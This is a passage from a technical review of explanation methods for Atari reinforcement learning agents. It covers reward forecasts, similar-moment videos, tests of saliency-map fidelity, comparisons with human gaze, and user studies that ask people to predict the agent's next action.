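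For the drone, down becomes (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) and up becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26). The total does not determine the list, since many different lists add up to 3.52, so Towers and colleagues could not train the network on the total alone. Their loss compares the lists entry by entry. A reward five steps from the next state is six steps from this one, so the target for each entry after the first is the preceding entry of the next state's list, multiplied by $\gamma$. The target for the first entry is the reward the agent received.

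Every entry is calculated as if the agent will take the same next action, the one with the highest total. This avoids a fault in some bar charts of reward by type, where each bar is calculated as if the agent will pursue only that type of reward.

Towers and colleagues drew the lists as bar charts covering 40 steps, with the discount divided out. The bars peaked every 8 or 9 steps in a Space Invaders frame, and about every 15 steps, or once a second, in Breakout. Training clips rewards, so in these games each step's reward is either 0 or 1, and a bar's height is the estimated probability of a reward at that step. In Space Invaders, the nearer peaks were sharp and the later ones spread over several steps. A spread-out peak is ambiguous, because five bars of 0.2 could mean one certain reward at an uncertain time or five separate rewards that are each unlikely.

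The charts can also compare two actions. In one Seaquest frame, the forecast for firing showed a reward slightly sooner than the forecast for waiting, and the two were the same afterward, so the agent would lose little by waiting. Grad-CAM can also be applied to the predicted reward at a single future step. In a Breakout frame, the map for the next step's reward centred on the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead put more weight on the bricks.

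Forty steps is less than three seconds of play. Towers and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so if rewards arrived at a steady rate, about 67% of the Q-value ($0.99^{40}$) would fall in the last entry, which the chart cannot break down. Grouping several steps into one bar extends the forecast but makes the timing less precise. Towers (2025) acknowledges in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* that games with very rare rewards remain a problem. Reading the charts also requires some knowledge of reinforcement learning, so Towers had the language model GPT-4o summarise them in a sentence.

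### Videos of similar moments

Dataset similarity explanations, also by Towers, show what the agent did after a similar moment in the past. They need a store of recorded frames and actions, 60,000 pairs in the first version, and a function $f$ that turns each frame $o_i$ into a list of numbers. For the frame to be explained, $\hat o$, the program finds the stored frame at the smallest distance:

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert f(o_i) - f(\hat o)\rVert_2$$

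It then plays the next 50 frames at ten frames a second. To find a second video, it excludes everything within 50 steps of the first match and searches again. The two five-second videos give the viewer some idea of how much the outcome can vary.

The function $f$ determines what counts as similar. Towers first used positions on a t-SNE map of the network's hidden activity, following Zahavy and colleagues' method. Two frames are then close if the network responds to them similarly, even if they look different. But standard t-SNE has no rule for placing a new frame on an existing map. Towers later switched to an autoencoder, which can encode any new frame.

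The search does not require the agent to have taken the same action in both frames, so a video meant to explain a move to the left could open with a move to the right. Restricting the search to frames with the same action would prevent this. A rare situation may also have no close match. Olson and colleagues ran into this problem when they used stored frames as counterfactuals, picking the most similar frame in which the agent acted differently. Even among 25 million frames, the best match sometimes had many more or fewer enemies than the original.

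Towers also tried videos that show a whole "skill" instead of a fixed 50 frames, using Zahavy and colleagues' clusters to decide where a skill begins and ends. A check on four games of Breakout gave little support to these clusters. Towers scored how well the action sequences of two stretches of play matched, from 0 to 1. Stretches that a person had labelled as the same skill scored 0.49 to 0.56, and those with different labels scored 0.33 to 0.41. But stretches from the same cluster scored 0.60, lower than the 0.64 for stretches from different clusters. This is partly because the clustering ignores actions.

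A video is easy to follow, but it shows what tends to happen next and leaves the viewer to infer why. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), people still identified a Ms. Pacman agent's goal correctly 53.0% of the time with these videos, compared with 34.9% with the summarised reward forecasts and 25% expected from guessing.

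### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the agent | Recorded play | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues' counterfactual states | hidden activity and final layer | 25 million frames, though a tenth gave usable results | new networks for each agent |
| GANterfactual-RL | frames and the actions chosen | 400,000 frames before cleaning | a new generator for each agent |
| SAFE-RL | weights | frames with actions and saliency maps | a new generator for each agent |
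| Temporal reward decomposition | the agent's own network, with a larger output layer | 1 million steps, plus 4 million steps of new play | retraining of the agent |
| Dataset similarity | hidden activity, or only frames with a suitable encoder | 60,000 frames with actions | none for the agent |

Retraining takes fairly little effort. Towers and colleagues trained new agents to imitate existing DQN agents before further play, which took about seven hours on one graphics card. In one set of runs, the new agents scored higher than the originals in Breakout (399 against 387), Space Invaders (1,444 against 1,324) and Ms. Pacman (2,756 against 2,433). Their Q-values were close to those of the originals.

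Towers suggests using the retrained agent either to replace the original or to explain it. Replacing the original is safer because the forecasts then come from the agent that is playing. Using the retrained agent to explain the original has the same weakness as using a surrogate model, because two networks can predict the same total reward but differ in when they predict the rewards will come.

GANterfactual-RL needs the least access to the agent. Unlike perturbation methods, it can work from a recording of frames and actions alone, but checking that its counterfactuals change the action still requires the agent.

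## Do the pictures report what the agent really uses?

An experimenter can check a counterfactual frame by running the agent on it. A heat map is harder to check, because nobody knows in advance which pixels the network relies on. Many researchers have instead inferred the agent's strategy from the bright regions.

### Reading strategies from heat maps

The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they first thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the blur map marked the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the shot, the map centred on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the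 ball and the opponent always behaved the same way.

A more ordinary possibility is that the agent remembers the ball from earlier frames, which the method leaves sharp. Blurring the ball once would then change little, even if the agent depends on it. Starting the ball from an unfamiliar position would help separate the two explanations, because a memorised routine should fail there and an agent that tracks the ball should cope.

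In Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues expected that, from early in the game, the maps would highlight places where the agent might dig a tunnel, but the agent seemed to enter and leave a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. In their example, the critic's map was fairly dark at first. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it kept doing so for the next 70 frames. This is evidence that this part of the wall affects the expected reward, but not that the agent is aiming there.

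The team checked the method on agents trained to depend on a few known pixels, and the maps marked those pixels clearly. The method can therefore find a strong cause of an agent's behavior, but this test doesn't show that a person can read an ordinary agent's strategy from its map.

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers test their interpretations of these pictures. They reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about Atari agents in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims were accompanied by an experiment.

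Those three experiments were fairly simple:

- In Ms. Pacman, an agent seemed to have memorised its route. The researchers put an extra pellet right beside the route, and the agent did not collect it.
- In Space Invaders, an agent tended to shoot from the left edge of the screen. When the researchers turned the triangular formation of ships upside down, it repeated the same strategy and failed to clear them.
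- In Seaquest, an agent seemed not to have learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. In further games, it died mostly from suffocation rather than collisions.

Other claims were much looser. Yang and colleagues wrote that their Enduro agent "celebrates in advance", because its map shifted from the cars to the countdown as the agent neared its target. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues doubt that anyone could falsify a claim about misunderstanding. But if "misunderstood" means that the agent treats divers as it treats enemies, a researcher could test part of the claim by swapping the diver and enemy images and counting how often the agent fires.

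To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues propose stating them in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, which leads it to steer the ball there. If this is true, moving the tunnel should move the bright patch with it.

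### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Blurring or masking changes the picture but not the underlying game state, so it may produce a screen that never occurs in play. Atrey and colleagues avoided this with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which an experimenter can set the game state, including the positions of objects. The game then draws a matching screen. They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and Amidar and made gradient, blur and object saliency maps of the same altered states.

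In the original Breakout frame, the blur map was bright around a tunnel. The researchers mirrored the bricks from left to right in one version, and mirrored the ball and paddle as well in another. The pattern around the tunnel did not persist in either version. They also shifted the bricks sideways in steps, and the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, which could have explained this, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left. The saliency still depended on the tunnel's location.

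The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. The agent might have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route, since the game is deterministic. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
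- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They ran 50 samples and followed the first 1,000 steps of each game. All four changes affected the agent's reward, some more than others, usually because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency. A value of 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean that there was no linear relationship.

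| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to zero | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random numbers | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Falling from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The object saliency correlations range from 0.041 to 0.274, and even at 0.274 one measure accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the other. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations are statistically insignificant, but their table gives three of the four p-values below 0.001. Either way, the small size of the correlations is more informative than their significance, because the p-values fit a sample of 1,000 separate measurements, whereas successive steps of a game are closely related. The analysis also kept the reward fixed and set saliency to zero after an agent died, which could produce some correlation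 by itself.

The third test concerned enemies in Amidar, which seemed brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, object saliency showed no consistent relationship with distance, and the correlations for the five enemies ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. When the experimenters moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.04.

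The blur maps gave a less clear result. Before the experimenters moved any enemies, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were closer to the player, with correlations between distance and brightness from −0.19 to −0.32. After the enemies were moved, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and most were close to zero. Distance itself therefore probably has little effect on brightness. In normal play, closer enemies may be brighter because of something else that tends to happen when they are near, such as the player being in a particular part of the maze.

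### How far the criticism reaches

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but cannot explain its behaviour without further evidence. Their experiments support this conclusion for claims about strategy. A map that highlights one tunnel does not show that the agent aims at tunnels in general, and a person's impression that the map highlights nearby enemies more brightly may not reflect how the agent avoids them.

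The experiments don't show that the maps are wrong about what the network computes. In Amidar, the maps correctly marked the score as important, since changing it harmed the agent, but their brightness did not indicate how much damage each change would do. In Breakout, the network may respond to a tunnel in one place but not in another, as the maps suggest. The later layers of such a network have separate weights for different parts of the screen, so the network can respond differently to a mirrored screen than to the original.

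The Breakout test also measured saliency rather than behaviour. Atrey and colleagues did not report whether the agent sent the ball towards the moved tunnel, which would test more directly whether it aims at tunnels. They tested two games and one training algorithm, and their agents had no memory.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that saliency maps explain a decision from the current state alone and ignore other possible causes, such as the agent's plan or goal. Even a perfectly faithful map of one frame cannot establish that an agent is "aiming", because aiming takes place over many frames.

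### Scrambling the weights

Researchers can also test fidelity without interpreting the maps. If a map reflects what an agent has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues introduced such "sanity checks" for image classifiers in 2018 and found that some saliency methods barely depended on the trained weights.

Huber and colleagues applied the checks to the five perturbation methods in their benchmark: occlusion, the blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME. The journal version appeared in July 2022. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pacman, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite and used 1,000 states from each game. For each state, they proceeded as follows:

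1. They made a saliency map of the trained agent.
2. They replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers and made a new map.
3. They also randomised the layer below and made another map, and continued until every layer was random.
4. They compared each new map with the first by the ranking of its pixels, its visual structure and its edges.

A high similarity is a bad sign, because the map has stayed the same although the network no longer computes the same thing. Most of the methods passed. LIME's maps kept similar edges, but this is harmless because LIME divides a given frame into the same patches whatever the weights are. The patch outlines therefore stay the same while the scores inside them change.

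A more serious problem was that the blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although this layer determines the Q-values and therefore the action. Huber and colleagues tried replacing the blur with black circles, which made almost no difference. They also tried scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions together, which made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

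A short calculation suggests why. Let $\Delta h$ be the change in the last hidden layer when a region is blurred, and $W$ the weights of the output layer. The outputs change by $W\Delta h$, and the blur score is half the squared size of this change. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $m$ actions, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\lVert W\Delta h\rVert^2\Big] = \tfrac12\, m\,\sigma^2\,\lVert\Delta h\rVert^2$$

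The map then shows how strongly each region disturbs the hidden layer, regardless of what the agent has learned about actions. It can look much like the original map. For a single action with weights $w_a$, the change is $w_a\cdot\Delta h$, which can be positive or negative and averages zero over random weights, so different weights can produce quite different maps.

This result matters for the Pong and Breakout readings, which came from the original blur method. However, those agents were actor-critics with a memory, while Huber and colleagues tested DQNs. The critic's map also uses only one output, so it avoids the problem of combining several actions.

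Passing the check is a minimum requirement. A method that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because the pattern would change with the weights. Huber and colleagues use the checks only to identify methods that do not work at all.

### Uncovering the screen

Their second test, the insertion metric, checks whether the brightest pixels in the saliency map have the most effect on the agent's output. It starts with a covered screen and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, or about 1.2% of the 84 by 84 image, beginning with the brightest. After each step, the agent runs on the partly uncovered screen, and the experimenter records its output for the action it chose on the original screen. If the brightest pixels are the most important, that output should rise quickly.

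The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the curve's width counts as 1, this is roughly the average output over the $K = 84$ steps:

$$\text{score} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(I_k)$$

Here $I_k$ is the screen after $k$ steps and $f$ is the output of interest. Huber and colleagues used two outputs. The first was the Q-value divided by its value on the real screen, which mostly reflects the state value, and the second was the advantage. They covered the screen with either black or random pixel values, which makes four versions of the test.

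The table shows the best method in each version, with the score of randomly generated maps in brackets. Scores are comparable only within a cell.

| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, random | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Frostbite | occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | random maps 0.40 |
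| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | random maps 0.89 |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |

SARFA was generally the best at finding pixels that affect the advantage, and occlusion at finding pixels that affect the state value, but in Breakout LIME did best in three of the four versions. The SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected never marked the game score, whereas the other methods' maps regularly did. This fits the earlier three-action example, in which only SARFA gave the score digits no weight.

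In two cells, random maps beat every method in the main comparison, apparently because most of the methods covered parts of the image with black or did best with that colour. When Huber and colleagues switched occlusion from black to grey squares, its Q-value score for Ms. Pacman rose from 0.54 to 2.98 in the test with random pixels. But in the test with black pixels it fell from 3.08 to 0.32, below the score of random maps. SARFA's scores reversed in a similar way when it used blur instead of black circles. A perturbation map therefore shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of change, and may be a poor guide to its sensitivity to another.

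Some of the high scores are also suspicious. The Q-value curve ends at 1 because the last screen is the real one, so an average of 5.65 in Frostbite means the agent gave many partly black screens far higher Q-values than the real screen. Random maps scored close to 0.5 in three of the games, which supports this reading of the scale. A map can score well by uncovering pixels that inflate the Q-value of a screen the agent never sees in play. Huber and colleagues also noticed that agents sometimes valued a completely covered screen more highly than the real one.

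Huber and colleagues also gave the methods an advantage that many users would not, by trying 4,918 combinations of settings and selecting among them with the same metric, using ten states to represent the game. A developer who instead adjusts a map until it looks reasonable may get a less faithful one. The ranking also covers only perturbation methods, not gradients, relevance propagation or built-in attention.

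### Can a map predict the action?

A different kind of test compares the importance scores with the agent's behaviour. A measure called λ-alignment evaluates whether the scores indicate which action the agent took. A closely related approach builds a function that reconstructs the action from the scores and counts how often the result matches the agent's action. In experiments on several Atari games, perturbation methods did significantly better by this standard than other attribution methods.

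This moves the test closer to what a viewer wants to know, because a map of the state value alone should do badly. But as with surrogate models, agreement on the action doesn't prove that the reasons are the same. If an agent always moves right when a ghost is on the left, a map that marks only Ms. Pacman's position might predict many of the moves correctly if the two positions usually occur together.

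### Following relevance through training

Beylier and colleagues designed their study partly in response to Atrey and colleagues' criticism. They measured the share of relevance that fell on each object at several points throughout training, instead of interpreting single maps, and tested whether these shares predicted how agents behaved when the game changed. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. The algorithms were A2C and PPO, which train actor-critic agents, and DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates a range of possible returns instead of only the average. All the agents had the same network design apart from the output layer.

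In Breakout, all four algorithms developed similarly at first. Before the agents' scores improved noticeably, the shares for the bricks and the score display fell, and those for the ball and paddle rose. Later the algorithms diverged, with DQN and QR-DQN shifting back towards the bricks.

To find out whether this mattered, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and compared the average reward $r$ over ten games with the reward in the normal game:

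$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{normal}}}{r_{\text{normal}}}$$

A value of 0 means no difference, and −1 means the agent scored nothing. They repeated the test after every million steps of training. The table gives approximate values from late in training.

| Algorithm | Normal reward | Share of relevance on bricks | Effect of new brick colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 400 | 20% | near 0 |
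| PPO | 400 | 20% | near 0 |
| DQN | 200 | 60% | close to −1 |
| QR-DQN | 400 | 60% | close to −1 |

QR-DQN scored as well as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so its score would not have revealed its weakness. As a control, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms, so the failures were not simply a reaction to an unfamiliar screen.

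The comparison still rests on two algorithms with high shares and two with low ones, which differ in many other ways. Beylier and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the size of the replay buffer, a store of past moves that the network learns from repeatedly, in DQN and QR-DQN. They tested sizes from 100 to 1,000,000 moves, with three agents for each setting. Larger buffers raised the share for the bricks from about 25% to 60%. DQN agents with small buffers paid less attention to the bricks and coped better when the colour changed. The effect on QR-DQN was weaker, so buffer size does not fully explain the differences.

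The differences between algorithms also appeared in the other games. A measure of separation, where 0 means the groups overlap completely and 1 means they are fully distinct, ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pacman. Its p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest that a test with 99 random reshufflings can give. The main Breakout findings also held with gradients, SmoothGrad and the blur method, in a smaller set of five agents per algorithm.

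Beylier and colleagues then built their own versions of Pong outside the Arcade Learning Environment to control the rewards. One version had a second ball that brought no reward. In another, the agent gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost one for missing it. They trained 50 agents on each. Agents put more relevance on the ordinary ball when only that ball brought rewards, and more on the second ball when both did.

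They also ran 20 trained agents per version through 100 trials in which the agent could reach only one of the two balls. The agents usually went for the ball with the larger share of relevance, even when the balls' colours were swapped. For agents trained with the worthless second ball, that ball still had some relevance, and they sometimes played it. A map that marked this ball therefore correctly showed that it influenced the agent, even though it was irrelevant to the reward.

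The study attributes the difference between the two versions to their rewards, but the second ball also moved differently. It bounced off the opponent's paddle in the version without a reward and passed through it in the version with one. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the reward. This problem doesn't weaken the link between relevance and the agents' choice of ball, which is what matters for judging the maps.

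The relevance shares match independent tests of behaviour, so they are stronger evidence than a reading of a few frames. They support broad statements such as "this agent depends heavily on the bricks", but they do not show that the map of a single frame explains a single move. For the actor-critic agents, Beylier and colleagues measured relevance in a layer common to the actor and the critic, so the shares do not separate the choice of action from the estimate of value.

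### Why agreement with human gaze is a different question

Some researchers compare an agent's maps with where people look when they play the same game. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known source of such data for Atari. It contains 117 hours of play by four amateur players in 20 games, with almost 8 million actions and about 329 million gaze samples. The average error in gaze position was less than 1% of the screen. The game paused at each frame until the player pressed a key, which gave players time to look around before deciding, though they could hold a key down to run it at 20 frames a second. One simple situation in Frostbite took a single glance and 217 milliseconds, while a more complicated one took several eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds.

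To compare human gaze with a saliency map, researchers blur each gaze position into a spot and measure how well the two images overlap. Guo and colleagues did this in 2021 with perturbation maps. According to Beylier and colleagues, the maps of the PPO agents in that study became more like human gaze during training, and this was associated with better performance. Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, report that the study's maps were closer to human gaze when the discount factor was below the usual 0.99, which made distant rewards count for less. They also report that agents failed more often when their maps diverged from human gaze.

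These findings describe how agents differ from people, but they cannot establish whether a map shows what the agent uses. A person sees fine detail only near the point of gaze and has to move their eyes to follow a ball. The network receives every part of the screen at the same resolution, so it does not need to concentrate on one place at a time. Gaze is also an incomplete record of what people use. Krauss and Yairi point out that a player can attend to something at the edge of vision, or remember it, without looking at it.

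Krauss and Yairi tried to capture this hidden part by inferring attention from the moves alone, for both human players and trained agents, in six Atari games. They trained one network to predict the player's next action and another to produce a mask that keeps only the parts of the screen needed for the prediction. During training, features from an unrelated frame partly fill the areas the mask leaves out. A separate setting caps the share of the screen the mask may keep, for example at 5%. The masks for human players were sparser than those for agents and closer to recorded gaze.

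Reinforcement learning agents guided by the human masks learned slightly better and more steadily than unguided ones, and did significantly better than agents guided by gaze. The masks are therefore useful for training, but as explanations of an existing agent they have the weakness of any surrogate model. Krauss and Yairi also switched off the score display and similar elements, so the masks cannot show whether an agent depends on the score.

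A map can agree with human gaze without containing any information about the agent. Zhang and colleagues note that motion and simple image features, such as brightness and edge direction, predict reasonably well where players look. A program that highlighted whatever moved on the screen would therefore match human gaze to some extent without running the agent. Huber and colleagues make a similar point about Puri and colleagues' chess-puzzle tests, which compared saliency maps with the pieces that human experts considered important. This comparison measures agreement with human reasoning, not with the network.

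Being faithful to the agent and matching human gaze conflict most when an agent has a flaw. The Amidar agent played worse when the displayed score changed, so a faithful map has to mark the score. A human player choosing a path through the maze has little reason to look there. A map that matched the player's gaze would look more sensible but would hide the agent's dependence on the score.

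## Do the displays help people predict the agent's next action?

A map that correctly marks the score display in Amidar is useful only if it helps a viewer do something. One test is next-action prediction, in which people look at a moment in a game and say what the agent will do next. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) formally defines the task as picking the agent's action $\pi(s)$ from a list, given a state $s$ and an explanation $E$ of the policy in that state.

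They call this an objective measure because it records what people can do, whereas a subjective measure records what people think of the explanation. For example, Zuo and colleagues showed people saliency maps from Enduro, Seaquest and Super Mario Bros. and asked whether each map matched their understanding and seemed reasonable. Viewers can answer "yes" because a map highlights what they already expected.

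Tests on people are uncommon. A survey by Milani and others, cited by Towers and colleagues, found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. In his thesis, Towers gives a non-exhaustive list of 44 methods and marks 14 as having a user survey. Gyevnar and Towers say that researchers who do involve people commonly ask them for ratings.

### What counts as a good prediction?

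A percentage of correct predictions means little without a baseline. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time among all 18 joystick actions and 25% of the time among the four actions of Breakout. Even these figures can be too low, because agents do not use their actions equally often. One of the Ms. Pacman agents that Qian and colleagues copied made the same move in every recorded state, so a viewer could predict it perfectly within seconds without knowing why it made that move. A safer test compares people who see the explanation with people who see only the game, at moments when the agent has a real choice, such as a junction in the maze.

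The highest possible score may also be well below 100%, because an actor-critic agent draws its action at random from its probabilities. If these are 0.2 for left, 0.7 for right and 0.1 for up, a person who knows them exactly does best by always predicting "right", which is correct 70% of the time.

Near misses are another difficulty. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, argue that scoring each prediction as simply right or wrong discards useful information, especially when there are many possible actions. They give partial credit based on the agent's own estimates. Let $\hat a$ be the agent's action, $a_i$ the action that participant $i$ predicted, $V$ the agent's estimated value for an action and $R$ its rank, with 1 as the best. The loss in value and the loss in rank are then

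$$LV = V(\hat a) - V(a_i), \qquad LR = R(a_i) - R(\hat a)$$

In the earlier three-action example, the agent goes right with a Q-value of 10.4, against 10.0 for left and 9.9 for up. Predicting "left" gives a loss of 0.4 in value and one rank, and predicting "up" gives a loss of 0.5 in value and two ranks. Loss in value depends on the scale of the rewards, so it is hard to compare between games. Loss in rank doesn't depend on that scale, but it doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between Q-values. For an actor-critic agent, a researcher would have to base the credit on action probabilities instead.

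Koujalgi and colleagues tested these measures with 86 people. Each person predicted four moves by a neural network playing a board game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a grid of 36 squares. Seven groups saw one, two or three charts of the network's scores for the squares, and a control group saw none.

| Move | Exactly right, out of 86 | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | the network's two best squares had almost equal values, 0.212 and 0.201 |
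| 2 | 3 | 62% chose the same wrong square, which was among the network's top four |
| 3 | 3 | 44% chose the same wrong square |
| 4 | 80 | the move won the game |

The groups can't differ much when almost everyone is wrong or almost everyone is right. Partial credit did not solve this, because moves 2 and 3 went from almost everyone being wrong to almost everyone being right. The groups differed significantly only on move 1 (p = 0.042), because one group did worse than the others. Koujalgi and colleagues ran several such tests, so this is weak evidence. Partial credit scores individual answers more fairly, but researchers still need to choose moves of medium difficulty.

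The timing of the explanation also matters. If people see it before they predict, it must not give away the answer, which Gyevnar and Towers note rules out any explanation that names the next action. Showing it only after each prediction avoids this problem, but the experiment then tests whether people learn something general from one explanation and apply it to later moves. The two most detailed experiments on visual displays differ in when they show the explanation.

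### Object saliency in Ms. Pacman

Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps on 40 people recruited from the University of Pittsburgh. Each person did two tasks based on five-second clips of a trained agent or similar short clips.

The matching task tested whether people could connect the saliency maps with the game at all. In each of 20 trials, participants watched a clip twice and then saw three maps, from before, during and after the agent's decisive move. They had to say whether the maps came from that clip. In half of the trials, the maps came from a different clip, in which Ms. Pacman was in the same part of the maze but moved differently.

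Participants were right 61.0% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14 points. With 40 people, that average is about five standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Participants improved with practice, from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

Iyer and colleagues then pooled the 40 participants' answers by counting how many people said "match" in each trial. When each matching trial was paired with each non-matching one, the matching trial received more "match" answers in about 81% of the pairs. This figure is higher than 61% because individual mistakes partly cancel out in a group. The task shows that people can recognise a map of a scene they have just watched. But they may have done so by following Ms. Pacman's position across the three maps, without using the shading that marks each object's influence.

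The prediction task was harder. Participants watched new clips that stopped just before a decisive move. Half then saw three screenshots leading up to the move, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same frames. Both groups chose among the directions open in the maze, over ten trials. The group with the maps was right 58.0% ± 12.8% of the time and the group with the screenshots 56.5% ± 10.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

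It would be wrong to conclude that the maps make no difference. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 20 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{12.8^2}{20} + \frac{10.4^2}{20}} \approx 3.7 \text{ points}$$

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −6 to +9 points, so the maps could have helped moderately, hurt somewhat or made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, the researchers would have needed about 85 people in each group. More trials per person would also help, because with ten trials, chance alone can give individual scores a standard deviation of up to 16 points.

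Iyer and colleagues do not give a chance level for this task. Chance depends on how many directions are open in the maze. A random guess is right half the time with two open directions and a quarter of the time with four, so an accuracy of 58% could be far above chance or only slightly above it.

The averages also hide differences between trials. The maps were better than the screenshots in trial 3 (p = 0.007) and trial 9 (p = 0.025), and the screenshots were better in trial 2 (p = 0.027). The effect of the maps varied significantly from trial to trial (p = 0.005), which suggests that they help in some situations and hinder in others. It is less certain which situations these are, because none of the three individual results would remain significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons.

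### The cherry or the pellets

In trial 9, Ms. Pacman was moving down and could either turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of the people who saw screenshots, 75% predicted that she would go for the cherry, and all but one of their written explanations mentioned it. Of those who saw the saliency maps, 60% correctly predicted that she would continue down, and they pointed to the dark shapes below her.

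Iyer and colleagues interpret this as a case in which the map corrects a natural but mistaken assumption. People know that a cherry is worth more than a pellet, so they expect the agent to go after it, but the map shows which objects influenced the agent's estimate.

However, the maps replaced the screenshots. The researchers acknowledge that people who saw the maps couldn't clearly see the surrounding maze or what each object was, and had to rely on their memory of the clip. They may have avoided the cherry because it no longer looked like a cherry, not because they inferred from the shading that the pellets mattered more. A third group shown the same shapes in uniform grey would help separate these explanations. A fourth group shown the screenshots and maps side by side would better reflect how a developer would use them.

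The maps may also have hinted at the answer, because object saliency is computed only for the action the agent chose. If the agent is about to go down, the map shows which objects affect the Q-value for going down, and these are likely to include the pellets below. A map for going left might have marked the cherry just as strongly. A viewer could therefore succeed by predicting a move towards the darkest shapes, without understanding how the agent compares its options. Showing one map for each open direction would remove the hint.

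If there was such a hint, it makes the overall result less favourable to the maps, since the group that saw them still did no better on average. Iyer and colleagues suggest that two practice trials were too little training, and that testing people in groups with a projector did not help. They also argue that equal accuracy shows both kinds of picture are useful. But both groups had also watched the clip, which alone might have been enough for a similar score.

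### Learning from past explanations

Anderson and colleagues ran a larger study with their own strategy game. Unlike the Ms. Pacman experiment, the study compared two kinds of display, separately and together. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and must attack one of four quadrants, which contain friendly or enemy forts, towns, cities and tanks. A random guess at which quadrant it will attack is right 25% of the time.

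None of the 124 participants had ever taken a course in AI or was majoring in computer science. About 78% had at least ten hours of experience with strategy games. The control group saw only the game and the score. The other three groups also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and gave a reason before they saw the agent's move and any explanation of it.

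At the end, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against a list of concepts. Four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, were worth 25% each. Finer points added a little, and errors took a little off. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in scores that each comparison accounts for, calculated from the published test statistics.

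| Comparison | p-value | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Both displays against neither | 0.005 | 12% |
| All who saw reward bars against all who did not | 0.012 | 5% |
| All who saw saliency maps against all who did not | 0.086 | 2% |

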